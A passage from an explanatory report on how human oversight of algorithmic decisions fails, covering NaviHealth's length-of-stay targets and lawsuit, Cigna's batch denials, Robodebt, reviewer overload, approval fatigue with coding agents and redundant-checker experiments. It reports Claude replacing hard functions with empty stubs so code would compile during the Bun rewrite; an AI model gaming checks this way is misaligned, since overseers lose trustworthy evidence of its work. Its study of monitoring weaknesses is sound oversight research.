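The eight-day figure is an assumption, and the calculation treats patients as independent. But with any realistic spread, tightening the margin makes it common rather than rare to miss the target by chance, so a case manager can be safe only by aiming below the prediction.

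Over a whole company's patients, chance differences would nearly cancel out, so a 1% overrun would reflect more than chance. NaviHealth's spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, but it also appeared in one case manager's personal goals for 2023 and in a presentation that tracked staff against it each month. Those staff met the target early in the year and gradually went over it in the summer.

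### What happened to staff who disagreed

Former employees said that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Others said that managers asked whether they needed retraining if they repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only former case manager who agreed to be named in STAT's report on the target. She lost her job in 2023, after the company had put her on a performance plan. She said the company dismissed her for missing performance goals, including length of stay, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Her case therefore doesn't show that missing the length-of-stay target alone could get someone dismissed.

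Caseloads made disagreement harder, because arguing for a longer stay takes time that a case manager may not have. One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a particularly busy week. With 40 patients, a 40-hour week leaves an hour per patient for records, meetings and calls to the family.

Managers also expected staff to defend the prediction to other clinicians. In a training document, NaviHealth told case managers how to respond if a nurse objected that a patient could not safely leave. They were to explain that the projection already accounted for the severity of the illness, and the suggested wording included the question "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said it had designed the document to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but even by that account the nurse had to prove that the software was wrong.

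Automation bias explains little of this. The case manager with the 17-day patient doubted the estimate as soon as it appeared, and others complained in internal messages about denials that they thought plainly wrong. They had noticed possible errors but found that acting on these had bad consequences for them or no effect.

Appeals might have countered that pressure by discouraging wrong denials. Patients can appeal a denial to an outside contractor, and Lynch said NaviHealth tracked how many appeals came from each case manager's patients. She said a supervisor told her that her number was too high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. This gave her a reason to talk patients out of appealing. If the company had counted only the appeals that patients won, she would have had a reason to avoid wrong denials.

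Some patients who won an appeal were soon denied again. A former case manager said that a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals, but received a third denial a few days later and lost that appeal. NaviHealth said that it asked about appeals to improve its services. It said that it repeated denials either because an obstacle to discharge had disappeared or because it disagreed with the contractor.

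### Each tier pointed to the other

Lynch told distressed families that she was only a messenger and that a physician would make the final decision. The physicians worked from files that case managers had put together. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were ending payment for patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some still on intravenous antibiotics. One physician repeatedly overturned their recommendations, and a supervisor told the staff that this reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and that poor decisions were inevitable at such volume.

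A senior clinical manager at NaviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained physicians to read every document in a case. But if the supervisor was right, neither the case manager nor the physician was testing the prediction. The case manager could rely on the physician to catch a mistake, and the physician had not read the notes that would have revealed it.

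Some physicians relied on the tool before the 3% target existed. In 2019, when NaviHealth was still independent of UnitedHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. Walter's notes recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The later targets can't explain that deference, though they may have increased deference after they were introduced.

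Management also decided which reviewers could approve care. Until November 2023, NaviHealth barred its frontline clinicians from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived permanently in nursing homes, and sent their requests straight to physicians. A current and a former employee said the physicians almost always refused. NaviHealth disputed this, but also said it did not know its denial rates. It said the rule existed because the cases were complex. It lifted the restrictions after what it called a standard review, shortly before federal audits began. "You tied our hands so tight," the current employee said of the change. The restrictions had made a target unnecessary for these patients, because they took the decision away from the reviewers most likely to approve the requests.

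### The savings behind the target

NaviHealth, founded by former Medicare head Tom Scully, offered to manage care for insurers' members for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital, and everyone would share the savings. In 2022, Patrick Conway, the executive who oversaw NaviHealth for UnitedHealth, and several colleagues reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. STAT put the annual savings at several hundred million dollars. UnitedHealth declined to give its own figure.

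Sharing savings gives a company an incentive to shorten stays, but that incentive affects a therapist with 27 patients only if managers pass it on, plausibly through the length-of-stay target. No public record shows how NaviHealth paid its case managers or physicians, or whether savings affected anyone's bonus.

There is also a reasonable case for shortening stays. For decades, nursing homes earned more by keeping patients longer, and some billed Medicare for care that patients did not need. Most patients would rather be at home, where they also have a lower risk of infection, and one former care coordinator supported the tool for these reasons. If stays were already too long, the target may have countered the incentive to prolong them, even though it was a bad incentive itself. Judging this would require knowing how patients fared after they left, but NaviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed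 study that compared its predictions with patients' outcomes.

The target makes such a study harder because when staff work to end each stay on the predicted day, the prediction comes true whether or not the patient has recovered. If NaviHealth adds those stays to its database, the tool will also learn from the company's own cut-offs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who researches algorithmic bias, pointed out that the length of past stays already depended on whether patients could afford to remain and whether they had family to help them at home.

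### The company's denial

UnitedHealth says NaviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It told STAT that medical directors make all adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria, and that neither a tool nor a performance goal tied to a single measure determines the result. It describes nH Predict as a guide that providers and families can use to understand what help a patient may need in the facility and at home.

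The company also says that it judges clinicians on many factors, which focus on the overall quality of their work and their support for patients. It says that supervisors looked into possible reasons when a case manager missed the 1% target, but did not apply the target to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. In 2026, Optum, the UnitedHealth division that contains NaviHealth, again called the accusation false in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. It said that qualified physicians, "not AI", decide what is medically necessary by following federal guidance.

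Much of this is compatible with STAT's reporting. A physician can sign every coverage denial while a target influences which cases reach the physician and what the case manager recommends. UnitedHealth's rebuttal is mostly about who made the final decision, while the documents are about how the company scored the people who prepared it. The two accounts do conflict over how supervisors used the score. Lynch said hers held her personally to the target, first 3% and then 1%. Personnel records could show whether her experience was typical.

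### The Lokken lawsuit

A court has now ordered UnitedHealth to produce some of those records in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a case that began in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

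The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from its predictions. The complaint cites STAT's articles for the 1% target, so it adds no independent evidence of that target.

The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, a figure that newspapers and social media have often repeated. They derive it from the share of denials that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed after a patient objected. Because patients choose which denials to contest, that share is weak evidence about the rest. In Potter's industry-wide figures for requests for advance approval in 2023, patients and providers appealed about 12% of denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 denials, roughly 96 turned out to be wrong and 24 right, while nobody tested the other 880.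 The true error rate across all 1,000 could therefore be anywhere between about 10% and 98%.

The complaint's claim that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal is even weaker, because it comes from a study of insurance sold under the Affordable Care Act, a different market from Medicare Advantage.

*UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reports that in February 2025 a federal judge let the plaintiffs pursue their claims for breach of contract. The judge dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining dispute is fairly narrow and concerns whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. A court could find that physicians decided them without settling whether a target skewed the recommendations the physicians received.

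On 9 March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, and documents analysing nH Predict. UnitedHealth had called the personnel records irrelevant and burdensome to produce. The judge refused the plaintiffs' requests for the tool's source code and for all disciplinary records, so the evidence may show more about how the company evaluated and paid its staff than about how it disciplined them.

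The order covers the period from January 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans used the tool. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the judge wanted a baseline for seeing how incentives and evaluations changed. The judge cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a finding rather than an allegation, but it can't isolate the effect of the target, because UnitedHealth hired a new contractor and adopted a new tool at the same time, then bought the contractor, and the 3% target came only in 2022.

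No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Elkins's *Order granting 163 Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave the company until 29 April to finish complying with the March order. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The two sides were still arguing over this defence in August. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) requires the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

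### Jobseekers in Poland, welfare debts in Australia

Managers can suppress overrides without a numerical target. In Poland's job centres, a computerised questionnaire sorted unemployed people into three profiles, and some managers discouraged or prohibited clerks from changing the result. Clerks also had little time for each person. They changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system.

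Like the Spanish police figure for VioGén, this rate does not show why the clerks went along with the system. Where an office prohibited changes, clerks had to keep the profiles whether or not they agreed with them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple data-matching rather than AI, went further and removed the reviewer from many cases. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records, spreading the annual income evenly over the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could therefore appear to have earned money while on benefits. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. The government expected large savings from pursuing many more cases and wrote those savings into its budget.

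The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, described how the scheme shifted the burden of disproving a debt to the recipient. In the first year, officers handled cases by hand but applied income averaging themselves. From 2016, an online system could calculate and raise a debt against someone who had not responded, without an official examining the case. Restoring the officers would not have solved the problem if they had kept relying on averaging, which the government conceded in 2019 could not on its own establish that a person owed anything.

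### Professionals who were free to ignore the AI

The reviewers in these cases had reasons to go along with the system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were under almost no such pressure, and they were no more likely to follow fair AI advice than unfair advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to make twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

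The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of AI they had.

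Neither system had much influence on the professionals' choices. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

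The AI still influenced the outcomes. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no clear gender preference, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Bias against Italian applicants persisted even with the fair AI. So a reviewer can reject many of a system's recommendations and still take on some of its bias.

The professionals in the experiment had no manager, no caseload and no penalty for disagreeing with the AI, and they disagreed constantly. NaviHealth's case managers often disagreed with their tool too, but said that acting on their disagreement put their jobs at risk. This rough comparison suggests that an employer can get people to follow a tool closely even if they don't especially trust it. It doesn't prove this, because the experiment used artificial choices and paid all the professionals in the same way. Measuring the effect of incentives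 would have required rewarding some participants for fairness, or for following the AI.

The finding that these professionals put company interests ahead of fairness comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, repeats the finding. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they rarely learned how their decisions had turned out. Without such guidance or feedback, an employer's targets are the clearest indication reviewers have of what it wants.

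### Paying a vendor from the savings

The agency that runs Medicare has since designed a programme with some of the same features. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, planned for six states from January 2026, technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. The agency pays these companies a share of the spending they avert. A qualified clinician has to review a request before a company can refuse it.

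If a vendor's share were 10%, it would earn $1,000 by refusing a $10,000 procedure. A wrong refusal would earn it as much as a right one, unless the patient or doctor challenged the refusal or an audit caught it. The clinician's review is supposed to prevent wrong refusals, but the clinician works for the vendor. The vendor would meet the requirement for clinical review whether it gave its clinicians a refusal target or shielded them entirely from the commercial side. The agency adjusts payments for the quality of a vendor's work, which helps to the extent that its measures detect wrongful refusals that nobody appeals.

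In WISeR, unlike NaviHealth, the government chose the payment rule openly and can collect data from the start. It could send a random sample of refused requests to reviewers who have no stake in the savings and compare their decisions with those of the vendors' clinicians.

### Cases that came to light because they went wrong

NaviHealth and Robodebt are well documented because people suffered and complained, which brought in reporters, lawyers and official inquiries. An insurer whose staff met a similar target without cutting off care to anyone who needed it would not have attracted this attention. Former employees who talk to reporters are also likely to be unhappier than those who do not.

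Cases found in this way are good evidence of how a target can affect review. The NaviHealth documents show that a large company scored clinical staff on how closely patients' stays matched a prediction, and the interviews show how some of those staff responded. A laboratory experiment couldn't have revealed either fact. But the cases can't show how often targets distort review in other organisations, or how many NaviHealth patients would have stayed longer without the target.

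NaviHealth's cut in the margin from 3% to 1% could help to answer the second question, because the same case managers were using the same tool before and after it. An analyst with the company's data could check whether they requested fewer extensions for similar patients in 2023 than in 2022, and whether more of those patients soon returned to hospital. The comparison would be imperfect because the company also faced growing numbers of appeals and, later in 2023, closer federal scrutiny. Some of these records may now reach the plaintiffs' experts, but ArentFox Schiff expects the material that UnitedHealth hands over to remain confidential.

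## What happens when there is more to review than people can check?

Even reviewers who have no targets and are free to disagree with the AI can run out of time. Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI system to judge whether new product listings are safe to publish, and the system makes 1,200 recommendations a day for people to check. A proper check takes ten minutes. Ten reviewers working seven hours each have 4,200 minutes between them. They can check 420 listings properly and leave 780 unread, or give every listing three and a half minutes. Checking all of them properly would take 29 reviewers.

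Whether it is better to look briefly at every listing or to check fewer listings fully depends on where the mistakes can be seen. If most are visible on the summary screen, brief looks will catch more of them. If finding a mistake means spending five minutes on the seller's safety certificate, brief looks will catch almost nothing, while 420 full checks would cover about a third of the listings. A marketplace that requires a signature on every listing commits its reviewers to brief looks, whichever kind of mistake is more common.

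Rushed reviewers also leave less evidence that anything is wrong. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are mistaken, or 60 a day, and a ten-minute check catches 80% of them while a short one catches 30%. With 29 reviewers doing ten-minute checks, the marketplace would correct 48 errors a day and miss 12. With ten reviewers doing short checks, it would correct 18 and miss 42. The reviewers would then approve 98.5% of recommendations instead of 96%, and a manager who saw only that figure might think the AI had improved.

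The detection rates are invented, but research on patent examiners supports the general pattern. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of promotions that gave examiners less time for each application. After such a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### Why the gap tends to grow

Naito writes the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs and *C* is the reviewer time available. Naito argues that review becomes nominal when the time needed persistently exceeds the time available. The load can grow by a percentage each year because AI makes extra submissions easy to produce, but an employer usually adds reviewers a few at a time.

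Suppose the marketplace employed 58 reviewers, about twice as many as it needs, and listings grew by 30% a year. The reviewers would fall behind after 2.7 years. Hiring ten more every year would postpone that to just over five years, by which time the marketplace would employ about 109. Slowing the growth in listings to 15% would give the same five years without any new hires. Naito's main result is that extra staff postpone the shortfall, but slower growth in the load postpones it far more cheaply.

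The volume of some real work is growing at such rates. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted large language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

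More accurate AI wouldn't necessarily let reviewers keep up. They could spend less time judging each item, but Naito points out that somebody still has to act on what they accept, and better systems produce more output worth accepting.

Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to settings where anyone can submit work, so nothing ties the volume of submissions to what reviewers can handle. A hospital that uses AI to read its own patients' scans may well keep up, because faster software doesn't by itself increase its caseload. Naito also excludes work that a machine can check for correctness.

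Hospitals and insurers can still create a shortage by employing fewer reviewers. If the marketplace used to employ 29 reviewers and bought the AI system so that it could manage with ten, hiring back the other 19 would cancel the saving. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns of organisations that keep oversight in name while shedding the capacity to scrutinise what machines recommend. It is a perspective article and does not estimate how common this is.

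Amazon has faced a version of this problem. After a series of outages that cost it orders, it added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with the help of AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the newsletter Last Week in AWS objected to a similar plan for mandatory reviews because it needed the very people Amazon had been laying off by the thousands.

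### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna designed its claim reviews to be fast. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and its partner The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In total, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes a claim, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for roughly 150 doctors.

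The system, called PXDX, is a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular diagnoses. An algorithm much simpler than current AI flags claims that do not match the list. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled. One director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

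Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and do not stop anyone from getting care. It declined to answer further questions, including detailed ones about the numbers. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had not worked on PXDX, doubted the company's explanation of why it built the system, because Cigna had been paying these claims before the system existed.

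Nobody read the files because a review could cost more than a denial saved. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per denial. If reviewing each claim had cost even $200, the reviews would have cost $3.6 million, more than the estimated saving.

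Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PXDX, told the reporters that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. On that view, the judgment was made when the list was drawn up, and the doctor's signature added nothing. But many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds, and the signature made it look as though a doctor had done so.

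The speed shows that the doctors were not assessing individual patients, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a good list could produce correct denials even if nobody read the claims. One wrong denial was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna first upheld the denial, saying he had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

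Few patients appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% to do so. According to a congressional letter to the company, which ProPublica also reported, about 80% of appealed denials were reversed in a different process, where approval is requested before treatment. As with UnitedHealth's denials, we can infer little about the uncontested cases from the ones patients choose to contest.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

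Programmers who use AI agents face the same problem at much higher volumes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer directed the translation of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, an average of about 49,000 lines a day. Someone who read one line every two seconds for seven hours without a break would read 12,600.

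Sumner read a good deal of the code side by side with the original, but could not have read all of it. Several other checks took the place of a full reading:

- Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million individual checks. Their authors had written them in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged. Sumner merged the code only after every test had passed on every platform, and confirmed that the tests were really running.
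- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.
- Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many kinds of memory error that had troubled the old version. At one point it reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching this process and correcting it. When Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins so that the code would compile, Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions rather than repairing the functions by hand, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

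The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before. The team has fixed all of them, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Most of the new bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that ran in every version of the Zig program was missing from the released version of the Rust program, though it still ran in the version developers use for testing. A tired human reader could easily have missed that too.

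Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The count also covers only the regressions that people have found. But Anthropic's coding product has run on the new version since June 2026, so mistakes that affected many users would probably have been noticed by now.

The Bun example shows why Naito excludes work that a machine can check. The tests cut the human time needed per line to almost nothing, so one engineer could handle a huge volume. Naito also objects that if AI verifies AI, somebody must then verify the verifier. That objection is weaker here because the tests gave Sumner evidence that did not depend on Claude's opinion.

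Few projects are as easy to check as Bun's new version, because the old version defined exactly what it should do and the tests predated the agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers who use agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers aimed for efficient oversight and did not expect it to be perfect. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is reasonable for a program with a million checks, but much less so for a new feature with five, especially if the agent wrote them.

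### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents usually ask for permission before they run a command that could change or delete something. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject the agent's plans for whole tasks much more often, 39% of the time.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

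The company published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check that it sells as part of the product, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers also had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and this may have made them either more careful or more eager to finish. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the people who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The study is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command during routine work, but weaker evidence of how often developers do so in their jobs.

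Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described the same decline in June 2026. In remarks reported by the news site The Next Web, he said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who run to every alarm on their first day and gradually stop after weeks of false ones.

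Brandwine was speaking from experience and gave no measurements. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, also notes that Amazon sells AI agents, which customers can use far more widely if no person has to approve each step. Amazon's alternative is to limit what each agent can do and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the result. Amazon added senior-engineer reviews after the outages, which suggests that it still wants people to check some changes before they take effect.

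### Do agents make their overseers worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of agents causes much of this decline. In their account, a developer wants the agent to finish a task but must also judge whether each step is safe, so every careful check delays the task. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and spread them across many places. People respond by approving requests without paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

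Over time, someone who delegates work gets less practice at it and becomes less able to recognise a mistake or take over when the agent fails. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge's factory operators did not face. Developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it to train or evaluate the next version. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are harder to check. The evidence they give for this loop is indirect, such as findings that people prefer and trust AI systems that flatter them.

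The claim that attention fades is well established and fits the learned carelessness that Parasuraman and Manzey described. Evidence that agents erode people's skills is newer and more limited. It includes self-reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though that study doesn't show that programmers lose the ability to spot a bad command.

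People may not adapt to reviewing agents' actions as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a longer plan is still unfolding.

Usage data give the reply some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) likewise counts real-time monitoring and steering as oversight, alongside checking the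 work afterwards.

People do not always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. In about a third of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others they already had what they needed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, stressing that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

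The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that users save their attention for the decisions where it matters most. That works well if the agent follows the plan. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers tend to assume it will.

### Good output or poor checking?

If an agent's commands are nearly always safe, approving 97% of them is correct, and a reviewer who rejected more would only slow the work down. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Between August and December 2025, its staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

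The approval rate alone cannot show how well reviewers are checking, because it depends on two unknowns, how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers notice. The rushed marketplace had a 98.5% approval rate because its AI was wrong 5% of the time and its reviewers caught 30% of the errors. An AI that was wrong 1.9% of the time, with reviewers who caught 80% of the errors, would produce the same rate. The rate is even less informative when dangers are very rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the approval rates of perfect reviewers and reviewers who approve everything differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

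Mitchell and colleagues propose several measurements that could separate the two explanations. The explanations predict different results when these measurements are combined with an independent check of approved items.

| What to measure | If the output is good | If reviewers have stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in approved items, when someone else checks them properly | Few | Many |
| Time spent as the items become more complex | Rises | Stays the same |
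| Rejections over a long session, with similar items throughout | Steady | Fall |
| Requests for more information when the stakes rise | More | No change |

The behavioural measures in the last three rows are easy to collect but also easy to misread. An expert may need little time for a complex item, and a fall in rejections over several months may mean that the vendor has improved the product. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that collecting such data amounts to workplace surveillance, and that measures lose their value once they become targets. For example, a reviewer who knows that the manager is timing each review can leave the file open while doing something else.

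Rechecking approved items is slower but gives a more direct answer. If someone rechecked 200 approved listings and caught every error, they would find about seven in the rushed marketplace, but only about one if the AI was good and the original reviewers were careful. At ten minutes each, the 200 checks would take one reviewer about five days.

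## Do more checkers make a decision safer?

The marketplace learns how many errors its reviewers missed by rechecking approved listings, but by then buyers could already see those listings. Many organisations try to catch errors earlier by having two people check the same decision. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram, two nurses calculate the same dose, and a bank may require two signatures on a large loan.

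Redundancy, the engineering term for adding backups, works very well for machine parts. If a valve fails one time in ten and a backup valve can do the same job, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third valve, the figure is one in a thousand. These figures hold only if the valves fail independently, meaning that one valve's failure doesn't make another's more likely. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet. Multiplying the engines' four small probabilities of failure would have made this seem practically impossible.

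The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of the AI's errors. A second, equally good and fully independent, would catch 80% of the errors the first missed, so the pair would catch 96%. But if each becomes a quarter less effective because the other is also checking, each catches 60% and the pair catches 84%, four percentage points more than one reviewer alone. If each caught only about 55%, the pair would do no better than one reviewer alone.

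Reviewers who miss the same errors do worse still. Suppose that 20 of every 100 errors are invisible on the summary screen that both reviewers use. A careful reviewer working alone catches the other 80. Two reviewers who each catch 60 of those 80 will together catch about 75, fewer than the careful reviewer.

### Why people slacken

Social loafing of this kind occurs even when people clap or pull on a rope together. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the conditions that encourage it. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own work merely duplicates their partner's. All three conditions are common when two people review the output of a reliable AI system.

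Working with others can also raise effort. People may compete if observers can compare their results, and they sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner. Organisations therefore have to test whether a second reviewer causes enough loafing to matter in a particular job.

### A simulated control room in Berlin

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have run several such tests. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, all but one of them students, act as operators of a chemical plant. They had to order chemicals, exchange coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To cross-check a diagnosis fully, participants had to click on two readings within a few seconds. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes.

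Some participants worked alone. Others learned that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only their joint result would count. Those working alone fully cross-checked an average of 112 diagnoses (78%), while those with a partner fully cross-checked 85 (59%). This difference is close to the drop in checking in the example above.

Together, the two partners covered 125 diagnoses, compared with 112 for people working alone. Had the partners worked independently and as hard as those working alone, they would have covered about 137. The second person therefore added 13 checks instead of 25, which was not a statistically significant increase. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit from the second person, but it does show that the benefit fell well short of what independent checking would have added.

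The pairs gained most of their advantage in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more, and people with partners slightly less. Both groups reported about the same motivation, so a manager who asked them about it might not have discovered the difference in checking.

The automation in that study never failed, so the study measured effort rather than errors caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included failures. People who expected only their team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined results of two partners were no better than one person's.

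Another group in the same experiments also worked with partners but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did. The reviewers of job applicants described earlier were only reminded that the decision was theirs, which had little effect.

### When the second reviewer sees the first one's answer

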